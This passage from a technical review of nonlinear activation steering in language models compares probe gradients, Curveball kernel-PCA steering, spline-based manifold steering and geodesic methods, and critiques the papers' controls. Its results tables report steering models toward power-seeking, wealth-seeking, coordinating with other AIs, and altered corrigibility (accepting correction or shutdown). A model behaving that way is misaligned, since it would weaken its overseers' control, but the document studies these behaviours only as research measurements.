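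In the example, the gradient at (1, 0) is zero because moving up or down along w would raise the latent by the same amount. From (1, 0.1), a step with η = 0.5 gives (1, 0.2), and from (1, −0.1) it gives (1, −0.2). Following the gradient therefore amplifies a concept that is already present but can't introduce one that is completely absent, as steering often aims to do. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes another method with an activation-dependent gradient, and its algorithm stops when the gradient is zero.

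A linear term solves this problem. In *WAQS*, Zhu and Khalili (2026) train a quadratic *probe*, a classifier that detects a concept from labelled activations. Its score is xᵀWx + wᵀx + b, where w is now a learned vector of weights and b a constant. The gradient, 2Wx + w, can be nonzero even where Wx is zero. They report that steering along this gradient matches or improves on constant steering vectors for truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

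This compares a context-dependent direction with a fixed one, and bilinear autoencoders still lack such a comparison. But the probe learns from examples of the target behavior, so its success doesn't show that latents learned without labels would steer as well. Zhu and Khalili's edited activation is a matrix times x plus a constant vector, so they can build the edit into the weights of a neighboring layer, with no extra computation when the model runs. The same holds for a single gradient step on a bilinear latent.

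### Editing inside a latent's eigenspace

Another way to avoid the matrix problem is to use the latent only to choose a subspace. The eigenvectors of W with nonzero eigenvalues span the latent's *eigenspace*. An experimenter can change the part of x inside this subspace and leave the part outside it alone.

In the example, the eigenspace is the line along w. Increasing the latent to 4 leaves the first entry unchanged and gives (1, 2) or (1, −2), so the experimenter still has to choose a sign. Removing the part of the activation inside the eigenspace ablates the latent exactly, turning (1, 1) into (1, 0). For a latent that is constant on a circle, the experimenter could rotate the activation around the circle. Following the gradient can't do this, because the gradient points straight inwards or outwards.

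The latent's value doesn't determine how far to rotate, so the target has to come from somewhere else, such as another input. Slides for *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* use the example sentence "Defendant arrested on a Monday". With a latent for days of the week, an experimenter could replace the activation's component in the latent's eigenspace with the same component from a sentence about Thursday. This interchange intervention would test whether the model uses that subspace to represent the day.

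This test would not use the bilinear decoder, so a good result would be evidence for the choice of subspace. The right controls would be subspaces of the same dimension chosen by other methods, including DAS and random selection. Composite latents suit the test better than unrestricted quadratic latents, because swapping the eigenspaces of an unrestricted latent would replace almost the whole activation.

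Editing along eigenvectors has a precedent. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) used eigenvectors of quadratic forms to construct images that mislead a classifier. Those forms came from the classifier's own weights, but a bilinear autoencoder is trained separately and may describe structure that the model doesn't use.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* names causal ablation as the most fruitful next step and suggests that knowing a latent's exact geometry could guarantee that steering stays on the manifold. The quadratic form alone cannot guarantee this, because a latent that is constant on a circle constrains only the activation's length in one plane and leaves the other 1,022 dimensions free. An edit could keep the latent at an ordinary value while pairing the part of the activation in that plane with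 a context in which it never occurs.

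## Curveball steering: moving in kernel PCA coordinates

In curveball steering, as in editing a bilinear autoencoder, an edited code usually corresponds to no activation. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes each activation by 20 coordinates that are nonlinear functions of it, adds a fixed step to those coordinates, and converts the result approximately back to an activation. The same step can therefore change different activations in different directions. The paper compares this method with a linear control in two language models.

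### Principal component analysis with a kernel

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first 20 directions gives each activation a code of 20 coordinates. The decoder is linear. It multiplies each coordinate by its direction and adds the results to the average activation.

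To find the coordinates, PCA only needs the inner products between activations. *Kernel PCA* replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity, called a *kernel*. Suppose an activation is a single number x, and take the kernel

k(x, y) = xy + x²y²

This is the inner product of (x, x²) and (y, y²), so kernel PCA here is equivalent to ordinary PCA on the two features x and x². For activations with more entries, a polynomial kernel such as (x · y + 1)² uses every entry and every product of two entries as features. An activation with 1,000 entries has about 500,000 such products, but kernel PCA doesn't need to compute them because it calculates a new activation's coordinates from that activation's similarities to the training activations.

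### The pre-image problem

The *pre-image* of a point in feature space is the activation that maps to it, and a shifted point usually has none. For example, if a number y has features (y, y²), then 1 has features (1, 1). Adding 1 to the second feature gives (1, 2), which has no pre-image because 1² is not 2. One remedy is to use the number whose features are closest to (1, 2). Minimising (y − 1)² + (y² − 2)² gives y ≈ 1.37.

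| x | Features after the step | Closest y | Change in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 2) | −1.37 | −0.37 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1.37 | +0.37 |
| 3 | (3, 10) | 3.16 | +0.16 |

The step in feature space is the same in every row. The change in x is smaller at 3 than at 1 because x² rises more steeply at 3, and it has the opposite sign at −1.

A search for the closest match can also stop at the wrong point. For the target (1, 2), the squared distance has a second, worse minimum at y = −1, and a downhill search that starts below about y = −0.37 ends there. *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA* (N'konzi and Klus, 2026) lists this sensitivity to the starting point among the weaknesses of search-based methods. A common alternative is to train a regression to predict activations from their coordinates, since both are known for the training data. Raval and colleagues do this for language-model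 activations, using kernel ridge regression.

N'konzi and Klus derive a simpler map for standard kernels, including polynomial ones:

D(z) = x̄ + Mz

Here x̄ is the average activation and M is a fixed matrix. This would remove the nonlinearity from steering, because a fixed step in z adds M times that step to every activation. In the example, their map takes x from the first feature, so adding 1 to the second doesn't change x. The pre-image method, as well as the kernel, therefore determines whether a fixed step in kernel PCA coordinates affects different inputs differently.

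N'konzi and Klus found that the nonlinear regression had up to 43.6% lower squared error than their own map on clean images of handwritten digits, although the advantage disappeared with heavy noise and enough coordinates. But when they tried to reconstruct points on two nested rings, the regression placed some points on the wrong ring. That test used a different kernel from the one Raval and colleagues used, so it is only a warning that a pre-image can land in the wrong class.

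### How Curveball steering edits an activation

For each behavior, Raval and colleagues collect activations from responses that show the behavior and responses that don't. They fit kernel PCA with a polynomial kernel of degree 2 or 3, average the codes in each class, and take the direction v from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. At each generated token, they encode the current activation x as z and replace it with

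x′ = x + D(z + αv) − D(z)

where α is the steering strength. This carries over the reconstruction error, as in the SAE experiments that add only the difference.

An activation generally has nonzero values on all 20 kernel PCA coordinates, so the representation isn't sparse, and the coordinates aren't individually named. The direction v mixes them and gets its meaning from the labelled responses. The experiment therefore tests a nonlinear edit but doesn't show the effect of clamping an interpretable latent.

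The linear control adds α times a unit vector that points from one class's average activation to the other's. It doesn't use PCA, although the paper sometimes calls it "linear PCA-based steering". Curveball steering would nearly reduce to this control if it used N'konzi and Klus's map, because that map turns the average of several codes into the average of their reconstructions. A step between the class averages in z would then become a step between the average reconstructed activations.

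### Results on two language models

Raval and colleagues tested steering at layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. For four behaviors, they measured how much steering raised the probability that the model chose the answer that matched the behavior in a two-option question. "Self-awareness" means identifying as an AI, and "corrigibility" means accepting correction or shutdown. For four traits, another language model scored free-form responses from 0 to 100. The table shows the increases, in percentage points for the behaviors and in points on the 0 to 100 scale for the traits.

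| Target | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

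Curveball steering won seven of the eight comparisons on behaviors but only three of the eight on traits, with one tie. On Llama, the linear method did better on corrigibility, humor, excitement and rudeness, leading by almost 60 points on rudeness. The paper's text is less favorable to Curveball steering on sadness than its table is. The gains of 100 on Phi are also odd, since they require every unsteered response to score 0 and every steered one to score 100.

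The paper doesn't control for edit size when comparing the methods. Raval and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each method and reported the best score. A strength of 1 moves the activation by a distance of 1 in the linear control, but the distance in Curveball steering depends on the kernel and the activation, so some of its wins may come from larger edits. The linear results on Phi make this a real concern. Linear steering barely changed the four behaviors there but raised the trait scores by 61 to 90 points. Linear edits at that layer can therefore have large effects, so either the vectors for the behaviors were poor or the strengths were too low. The scores also measure only the target behavior, not how much either method damaged the text.

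### Is the activation space curved?

Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature and support this in two ways. First, they trained neural networks to compress activations into short codes and decode them. For 500 pairs of activations per concept, they divided the length of the shortest path along the surface of decoder outputs by the straight-line distance. Many ratios were well above 1, which they interpret as evidence against a flat activation space.

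However, they measured the path's length in activation space but the straight-line distance between the compressed codes. A flat decoder that doubled every length would give a ratio of 2 everywhere, so the ratios don't establish curvature unless the decoder's scaling is ruled out.

The paper also compares linear and Curveball steering on synthetic points on spheres in a 512-dimensional space, using smaller spheres for higher curvature. The two methods performed similarly at low curvature. At high curvature, linear steering pushed points far off the sphere, while Curveball steering kept them about three times closer to the surface. But the steering strengths ranged from 0 to 20 at every curvature, while the radius shrank from 100 to 0.5, so the same linear step was 200 times as large relative to the radius at the highest curvature as at the lowest.

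The pre-image method may also have helped. In the synthetic test, it returned a weighted average of training points, which can't leave the region between them however large the step is. This makes Curveball steering safer at extreme strengths, whether or not it follows the curve well.

### Clusters that need different directions

Their more detailed explanation is that a single steering vector has to compromise between groups of activations that need different vectors. They clustered the activations from non-corrigible answers and computed a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed considerably from the overall vector and themselves formed groups. The example fits this explanation poorly, because it comes from Llama's corrigibility data, where linear steering did better.

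They then took a very small step in kernel PCA coordinates from each activation and found that the resulting displacements pointed in several distinct directions. The paper's definition of these displacements omits the correction for reconstruction error. When the step is small enough, the displacements consist mostly of that error, so they are weak evidence about steering directions.

The size of the edits fits the results better. On the three targets where Curveball steering clearly won (self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking on Llama), it tended to move activations farther if they were farther from the paired activation with the desired behavior, with correlations of 0.54, 0.43 and 0.38. The correlations were close to zero for most other traits and −0.42 for corrigibility. Raval and colleagues suggest using this correlation to decide which method to apply.

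If the gains come from choosing a suitable distance, a linear method could achieve them too by clamping the activation's position along the linear direction. The paper's control adds a fixed amount instead, so it doesn't test this explanation.

An edit can depend on the input without using a curved map. *IDEEA* (2026), for example, assigns an activation to its nearest cluster and uses that cluster's own straight steering direction. Curvature is easier to isolate when steering follows a single fitted curve, as in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators. If that curve is a straight line with evenly spaced coordinates, the edit becomes one fixed vector.

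### A second test, with other adaptive methods

*Kernelized Activation Steering* compares Curveball steering with linear addition and two other methods whose edits depend on the input. One uses clusters of activations. The other is the paper's own method, which follows the gradient of a kernel score to move an activation towards nearby examples of the target behavior and away from nearby counterexamples. The test used Gemma-2-9B-it with a system prompt that discouraged the behavior. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the model chooses the answer matching the behavior.

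| Behavior | Unsteered | Linear | Curveball | Clusters | Kernel gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 27.5 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| Corrigibility | 0.1 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 38.8 | 43.5 |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 55.0 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 1.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 58.5 |

Curveball steering beat linear addition by less than 2 points on two behaviors and lost by 12 and 18 points on two others. No method had much effect on two more behaviors. In separate tests on refusal, Curveball steering did much worse than linear addition. The paper cautions that its small reference sets may have put Curveball steering at a disadvantage. It gives their size as 256 activations, while Raval and colleagues fitted kernel PCA on 1,500 to 2,000.

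The kernel-gradient method scored highest on all four behaviors, although its lead over linear addition was under 1 point on the first. It needs no pre-image and usually takes a single straight step, so an input-dependent direction can help without a curved path. But the cluster method and Curveball steering both scored lower than linear addition on two behaviors, so making the edit depend on the input does not guarantee an improvement.

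A steering path can curve even if the natural activations do not lie on a curve. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains a model to move activations in small steps, and finds that the paths start in a shared direction and then bend towards regions specific to each concept. The bend shows only that the learned edit changes direction along the way.

### Separating curvature from input dependence

Neither comparison includes a control that separates these explanations. Running Curveball steering with a degree-1 polynomial kernel would be a useful one. Raval and colleagues included degree 1 in their search for kernel settings but report no steering results for it. N'konzi and Klus point out that the usual regression wouldn't exactly reproduce ordinary PCA's decoder at degree 1, but a linear regression would still turn a fixed step into a fixed vector while keeping the 20 coordinates and the carried-over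 error.

Other controls could reuse the vectors that Curveball steering adds. An experimenter would record these vectors on a set of activations, then steer new activations with one of the following:

- the vector that Curveball steering computes for that activation
- the average vector of the nearest cluster
- the average vector over all activations
- a vector computed for a randomly chosen activation

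All the edits should have the same length. Similarly, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses a common scale of angles to compare methods that rotate activations.

If the cluster averages steered as well as the individual vectors, a few fixed directions could replace the curved map. If the individual vectors steered better, variation within clusters would matter, as expected if the activations lie on a curve. Showing that the edits follow that curve would also require checking that the edited activations stay close to natural ones.

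## Steering along curves fitted to days, numbers and other ordered concepts

Nobody knows what curve the activations for a trait such as rudeness should form, so it is hard to tell whether Curveball steering follows a real one. Steering along a curve is easier to test on concepts with a known order. The days of the week form a loop and ages form a line, so an experimenter can fit a curve to the activations, move along it and check whether the output passes through the values in order.

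Three papers from 2026 develop this approach. They come from overlapping teams at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

### Fitting a curve through averages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They record the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at a late layer (28), and keep its top 64 principal components. They average these activations over all prompts with the same correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the average for Wednesday. Finally, they fit a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve that passes through every average in order. For days and months, the curve closes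 into a loop.

Write s(u) for the point on the curve at coordinate u. For letters and ages, u is the value's place in the sequence. For days and months, it is an angle around the loop. To steer from u₀ to u₁, the experimenter raises t from 0 to 1 in one of two formulas:

- Along the curve: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)
- Along the straight line: (1 − t)s(u₀) + t·s(u₁)

The function s works like a nonlinear decoder with a single latent, u. But the researchers chose this coordinate themselves, whereas a dictionary would have to learn it from unlabelled activations. They also replace each prompt's own position with a preset one, so every prompt receives the same target. The experiment therefore compares two paths and doesn't test how the effect of one edit changes with context.

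### Days, months, letters and ages

The four tasks use simple addition on weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each task, the researchers steered between up to 50 pairs of values, with 50 points on each path and 16 prompts at each point. They recorded the probability of every value on the task's list and grouped all other tokens together.

Steering along the curve moved probability steadily through the intermediate values, while steering along the straight line made it jump between distant values. Near the middle of some straight paths, the unrelated tokens together became more likely than any single value.

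To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the model's unedited output distributions for each value and fitted a second curve through those averages. A steered output p then has a distance to the nearest distribution q on this output curve:

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

The distance is zero if the output matches the nearest natural output. If the output is split evenly between Monday and Thursday and the nearest natural output is almost entirely Monday, the distance is about 0.35. The distance can be close to zero for an even split between Monday and Tuesday, because the output curve passes between them. The table gives the distance summed over the 50 points of a path and averaged over pairs and prompts.

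| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve's total was lower than the straight line's on every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average, but the absolute difference varied much more between tasks. On weekdays, the straight line scored 0.93. A path would get that score if fewer than three of its 50 points were even splits between distant days and the rest matched the output curve perfectly. So on weekdays, the straight line gives fairly natural outputs for most of the way, with a short unnatural jump. On ages, it scored 13.49, which would take about 39 evenly split points.

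Along the curve, the researchers replaced only the activation's components in the 64 main directions, but along the straight line they replaced the whole activation, which could have damaged the outputs regardless of curvature. However, there are only 49 weekday prompts and 48 letter prompts, so 64 directions should cover all the variation within each set, and the two methods should be equivalent there. The curve's advantage was about as large on these tasks as on months and ages, so the difference in method probably explains little of the result.

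A more serious gap is that the straight line skips the averages in between. A stronger control would be a path of straight segments from Monday's average to Tuesday's, then to Wednesday's, and so on. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, this path would stay at least 0.90 from the center, while a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of it.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, steered along broken lines of this kind at layer 19 of the same model for temperatures, ages, years, colors and days. They report that the output changed smoothly. They didn't compare the broken lines with a fitted curve or a direct line, but their result suggests that passing through the intermediate averages may matter more than the exact shape of the curve between them.

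### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They picked 20 points along the output curve, started from a straight path in activation space, and adjusted that path until the model's outputs matched the 20 distributions as closely as possible. The adjustment used only the outputs, so it did not directly push the path toward the activation curve.

The adjusted paths moved towards the activation curve. The researchers measured the match with R², where 1 means the path lies exactly on the curve. The adjusted paths scored 0.75 to 0.78 on weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. On ages, they scored only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for straight lines.

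This is good evidence that the curve reflects something about how later layers use the activation. But on three of the tasks, the researchers also penalised activations of unusual length, to discourage the optimiser from using very long ones as a shortcut. Natural outputs can therefore come from unnatural activations, and hidden pathways pose the same problem for steering experiments.

The forward test also worked with two coordinates. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, from which it learned which words were neighbors. They fitted a surface through the 25 averages, using the true row and column as coordinates. Changing one coordinate moved the model's predictions along that axis of the grid, with little movement along the other axis. Ideally, two latents of a nonlinear decoder would behave like this, but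 here the researchers supplied both coordinates.

Their last example is a small video model trained on a game in which a car climbs a hill. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line blurred the car or put it in an ambiguous place. The numerical scores are less informative than the pictures because the researchers calculated the "output" distribution over car positions from the activation's distances to points on the activation curve, so the output and activation geometries agree partly by construction.

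### Steering a guess about a distribution

No day lies between Monday and Tuesday, so the spline's path between their averages is a guess. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity that has real intermediate values. Llama-3.2-1B reads a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution and predicts the next one. After about 100 numbers, its predicted probabilities closely match the distribution that produced the list. Each activation then corresponds to a known mean and standard deviation.

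They averaged last-layer activations for each mean from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and found that the averages form a curve. They then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. When they steered along a straight line, the predicted mean reached 500, but the predicted standard deviation was far above 100. Steering along a spline fitted through the averages kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. The paper shows this in plots without a summary score, so the size of the spline's advantage is unclear.

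They attribute the widening to curvature, but a straight edit at the last layer doesn't have to fail. After that layer, the model only rescales the activation and applies a linear map to get one score per number. If we ignore the rescaling, each score halfway along the line is the average of its values at the two ends. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score of the number k is

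−(k − μ)²/2σ²

plus a constant. Averaging this expression for μ = 300 and μ = 700 gives the same expression with μ = 500 and an unchanged σ. The widening must therefore come from the rescaling, or from model outputs that aren't exactly normal, for example in how they treat very unlikely numbers.

Wide predictions can also occur without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the input from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through, the model's predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight edit moves outside the set of activations with a standard deviation of 100, but it may pass near activations that the model forms when its evidence changes. So whether an edit counts as off-manifold depends on which natural inputs the experimenter collected.

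A second comparison used linear probes that read the mean from an activation. Adding the difference between the probe directions for 700 and 300 again changed the standard deviation. Letting the direction vary with the mean kept the standard deviation stable only for means between about 300 and 500, but it did so without following a curve through the averages.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides up a curve

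None of these steering experiments edits a dictionary's latents. Bhalla and colleagues provide the link by studying how an ordinary SAE represents a curved concept. They start from a model of activations called the *additive mixture of manifolds*:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + … 

Each mᵢ is a position on one concept's curve or surface, fᵢ maps that position to a point in activation space, and only a few concepts are present at a time. If every concept is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual view of features as directions. In general, it has the form of an additive decoder with one block per concept.

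They prove results for the mixture but don't claim that networks satisfy it. In a counterexample from another Goodfire paper, Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then added the two displacements to predict the activation for other combinations of mean and standard deviation. The predictions missed the true averages. Some interaction between the two is expected at the last layer, because expanding the formula above gives a term kμ/σ². The same change in the mean changes this term 16 times as much when σ is 50 as when it is 200.

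Under the mixture, an SAE can represent a curve in several ways. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents is active all along the curve, and their decoder directions span the flat space that contains it. A circle lies in a plane, so by this definition two latents are enough. In *tiling*, different latents cover different stretches of the curve. When each stretch has roughly one latent, the paper calls this *shattering*. In *dilution*, another form of tiling, many overlapping latents cover each stretch, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

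The paper proves that accurate reconstruction implies capture if the dictionary contains the right group of directions and all its directions are close enough to perpendicular. But the proof uses an idealised encoder that allows negative latent values. Latents in a standard SAE can't be negative, so two latents can only produce points in the wedge between their directions. A full circle around the decoder's offset needs at least three latents, and a sparsity penalty favors solutions where each is off for part of the circle, so the design naturally leads to some tiling.

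Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic activations with known answers, built from 48 shapes that included circles, spheres, spirals and line segments. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding together one point from each of four shapes. They then trained SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active, and measured how well a few chosen latents reconstructed each shape's contribution.

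Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAEs used the same latents for unrelated shapes, and with many more, they diluted the shapes. This optimum is surprisingly low, because the eight types of shape need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so four shapes need about 10, which four latents can't span. Another analysis, of which latents are active together, separated the shapes most cleanly at 8 to 16 active latents. The best sparsity therefore depends on the measure, even in data that fit the theory exactly.

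They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with at least 32,768 latents each, and examined curves for concepts such as years, days and colors. Reconstruction of a curve kept improving as they added latents, even when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so they classified these SAEs as diluted. Individual latents responded to limited ranges. For years, some tracked the last digit, activating once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

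### Does tiling explain why single-latent edits fail?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains why steering with single latents is often weak or unreliable. They argue that if a latent covers only a patch of a curve, changing it alone pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

For example, suppose an SAE has one latent per day, with decoder directions of length 1 evenly spaced around a circle. On a Monday activation, Monday's latent is 1 and the others are 0.

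| Edit | Direction of the result | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp Wednesday to 1 | Tuesday | 1.25 |
| Clamp Wednesday to 10 | Within 6° of Wednesday | 9.8 |
| Clamp Wednesday to 1 and ablate Monday | Wednesday | 1 |

Clamping Wednesday's latent to 1 adds Wednesday without removing Monday, so the activation points to Tuesday. A stronger clamp fixes the direction but leaves the activation far outside the circle. Editing both latents correctly produces Wednesday, even with a linear decoder. If tiling is the problem, either a nonlinear decoder or editing a group of latents together could solve it.

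There is direct evidence that SAEs tile curves, but the claim that tiling leads to poor steering is an inference. It appears in a note on earlier negative results. In their own steering, the researchers moved activations between averages in PCA coordinates. They didn't clamp an SAE latent, measure how far the activation moved from the curve, or check whether this distance predicted failure.

Other causes also matter. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled steering scores by choosing better latents, while still editing them linearly. Many steering targets have no obvious order. A latent for a bridge, for example, may not cover part of any curve, so tiling may explain failures for days and years without explaining low scores on a general benchmark such as AxBench.

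A direct test would use the days of the week and an SAE whose day latents are already known. On prompts whose answer is Monday, an experimenter would compare three edits, which are clamping Wednesday's latent, clamping it while ablating Monday's, and moving to Wednesday along the fitted curve. If the latents tile the curve, the second edit should do nearly as well as the third, and both should leave the activation closer to natural activations than the first edit does.

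### Labels, order and the missing latent

Curve fitting needs labelled examples of every value and, in most of these experiments, a known order. Nobody has a list of intermediate values to average for an ordinary steering target such as refusal. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as open cases, along with outputs longer than one token. In their four language tasks, the steered concept is also the answer itself, so following the curve and producing the outputs in order are closely related. They would be less closely related for a trait that affects a whole response.

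*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labelled averages by computing shortest paths under a learned measure of distance. The method reliably reached the target value on a standard set of four arithmetic tasks, but its paths gave more natural outputs than the baselines only on tasks with fewer possible answers. Long sequences of values therefore remain difficult without labels.

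A single curve may be too simple even for weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the questions they gave Llama 3.1 70B by how many days each question added, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed its own loop, and together the loops formed a curved cylinder. In the three groups with the smallest additions, moving around a loop still produced the days in order, but the model was less certain for larger additions. Averaging over all the questions would have merged the loops and hidden the second coordinate, the number of days added.

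A good path between averages also doesn't show that one latent controls the concept. The averages give each day's location in activation space, but the experimenter assigns each day a coordinate on a loop. For a dictionary to offer the same control, its encoder would have to learn that coordinate without labels and compute it correctly for new activations. Changing only the coordinate would then have to change the answer from Monday to Wednesday without altering the activation's other content.

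## Autoencoders whose decoder is a neural network

In the spline experiments, the researchers supplied the coordinate along the curve. An autoencoder whose decoder is a neural network could learn such a coordinate from unlabelled activations, because the decoder can approximate almost any curve. But a latent learned this way has no natural scale, so shifting it by the same amount can change the activation slightly at one code and greatly at another.

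### Equal shifts, unequal edits

Take a decoder with one latent and two outputs:

D(z) = (z, z²)

For a decoder that maps z to (z, z²), the local direction is (1, 2z), which has length √(1 + 4z²). This length is 1 at z = 0 and about 6.1 at z = 3, so a tiny change in z moves the output about six times as far at 3 as at 0. Larger shifts also have unequal effects. Raising z from 0 to 1 moves the output by (1, 1), a distance of 1.41, while raising it from 3 to 4 moves the output by (1, 7), a distance of 7.07. Starting from 3, a shift of about 0.22 is enough to move the output by 1.41.

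Shifting the latent by 1 therefore doesn't determine the size of the edit. An experimenter who tuned the shift on inputs where z is near 0 would make edits five times as large on inputs where z is near 3.

The latent's scale is also partly arbitrary. Training rewards good reconstructions, and a network could reconstruct the same curve equally well with the latent w = eᶻ. Raising w by 1 moves the output by 0.84 when starting at z = 0, but by only 0.30 when starting at z = 3, so with w the larger edit is now the one that starts at z = 0. A linear decoder leaves only one scale per latent to choose, and that scale applies everywhere.

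### Measuring distance through the decoder

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, solve this by measuring distances where the decoder's output lives. They work with variational autoencoders, which typically have a few latents and a network decoder. Let J(z) be the matrix whose columns are the local directions at z. A small change δ in the code moves the output by J(z)δ, and the squared length of that movement is

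δᵀG(z)δ, where G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z)

G is the *metric* that the decoder induces on the codes. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the local directions, and its other entries measure how much two latents push the output in similar directions. In the example, G(z) = 1 + 4z². The length of a path through the codes is the sum of the small lengths along it, and a *geodesic* is the shortest path between two codes. A straight line between codes is always a shortest path when the decoder is linear, because G is then the same everywhere, but with a network decoder the geodesic can bend, changing several latents at different rates.

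Ordinary distances between codes can be misleading. Arvanitidis and colleagues clustered the codes of handwritten digits using both ordinary and geodesic distances. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, switching to geodesic distances raised the score for recovering the right groups from 78% to 94%. Scores for two other sets of digits rose by 12 and 16 points.

A geodesic rarely has a formula, so researchers search for the path. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) trains a small network to trace the path, minimising the path's length. To measure curvature for Curveball steering, Raval and colleagues split the path into points and adjust the ones between the fixed ends.

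For a small edit to one latent, the experimenter can calculate the shift by dividing the intended distance by the length of the local direction, without computing a geodesic. In the example, moving the output by 0.1 takes a shift of 0.1 at z = 0 and about 0.016 at z = 3. These edits are equally large in activation space, but later layers may still respond to them very differently.

### The shortest path can leave the data

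A geodesic stays on the surface that the decoder can produce, but natural activations may occupy only part of it. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 1 and the decoder has two latents, a radius and an angle:

D(r, θ) = (r cos θ, r sin θ)

Changing only the angle latent from 0 to 90 degrees at r = 1 follows the circle for a distance of 1.57 and stays close to the data. The geodesic is shorter, at 1.41, but it leaves the data because it cuts straight across the disc, and its radius falls to 0.71 halfway.

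Arvanitidis and colleagues reduce this problem with a decoder that also estimates its own uncertainty, σ(z). This adds a second term, JσᵀJσ, to the expected metric, where Jσ is the Jacobian of σ. Paths that run into uncertain regions become longer, so geodesics tend to avoid them. This works only if the uncertainty rises away from the data. In their tests, an ordinary network's estimate was sometimes high and sometimes low there, so they replaced it with a function guaranteed to grow with distance from the training codes.

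Raval and colleagues averaged G over several decoders instead. The average equals the metric of the mean Jacobian plus a term for how much the Jacobians differ, so it also lengthens paths through regions where they differ. A single dictionary decoder that outputs only a reconstruction provides neither warning.

### Steering along learned shortest paths

Oozeer and colleagues apply this mathematics to language models, but put the metric on activation space. It measures how much a small change in the activation x changes the model's output. Let F(x) be the square roots of the model's probabilities for each possible answer, plus one entry for all other tokens. The metric is J_FᵀJ_F, where J_F is the Jacobian of F, and the shortest path between two activations is the one along which the output changes least in total.

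Computing J_F requires repeated passes through the rest of the model, so they train a *geometry-aware generative autoencoder*, or GAGA, as a cheaper substitute. Its encoder and decoder are small networks, with one latent per possible answer: 7 for weekdays, 12 for months, 22 for letters and 91 for ages. The main training term pushes the distance between two codes to match the distance between the model's outputs on the two prompts. The metric on activations then comes from the encoder's Jacobian, J_E:

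G(x) = J_E(x)ᵀJ_E(x) + εI

The small constant ε is necessary because the activation has 4,096 entries and the weekday code has only seven. If ε were zero, the path could move in thousands of directions without penalty.

Each path starts as a series of points along the straight line between two activations. The ends stay fixed while an optimiser moves the 49 interior points to make the path as short as possible. Each point then replaces the activation at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. An appendix describes decoding the points from latent space, but according to the description of the main runs, they are inserted directly. Those edits therefore don't use the network decoder, and the results don't show how well steering through such a decoder works.

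The method needs a list of possible answers and the model's output probabilities, but not labeled prompts or an ordering of the answers. The evaluation still uses labels, because each path runs between the average activations for two known answers.

Straight-line and spline steering fit into the same framework. If the metric is the identity matrix everywhere, the shortest path is a straight line. If the experimenter restricts steering to a fitted curve and measures length along it, the shortest path follows the curve almost by definition, since the restriction has already fixed the route.

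### Results on the four arithmetic tasks

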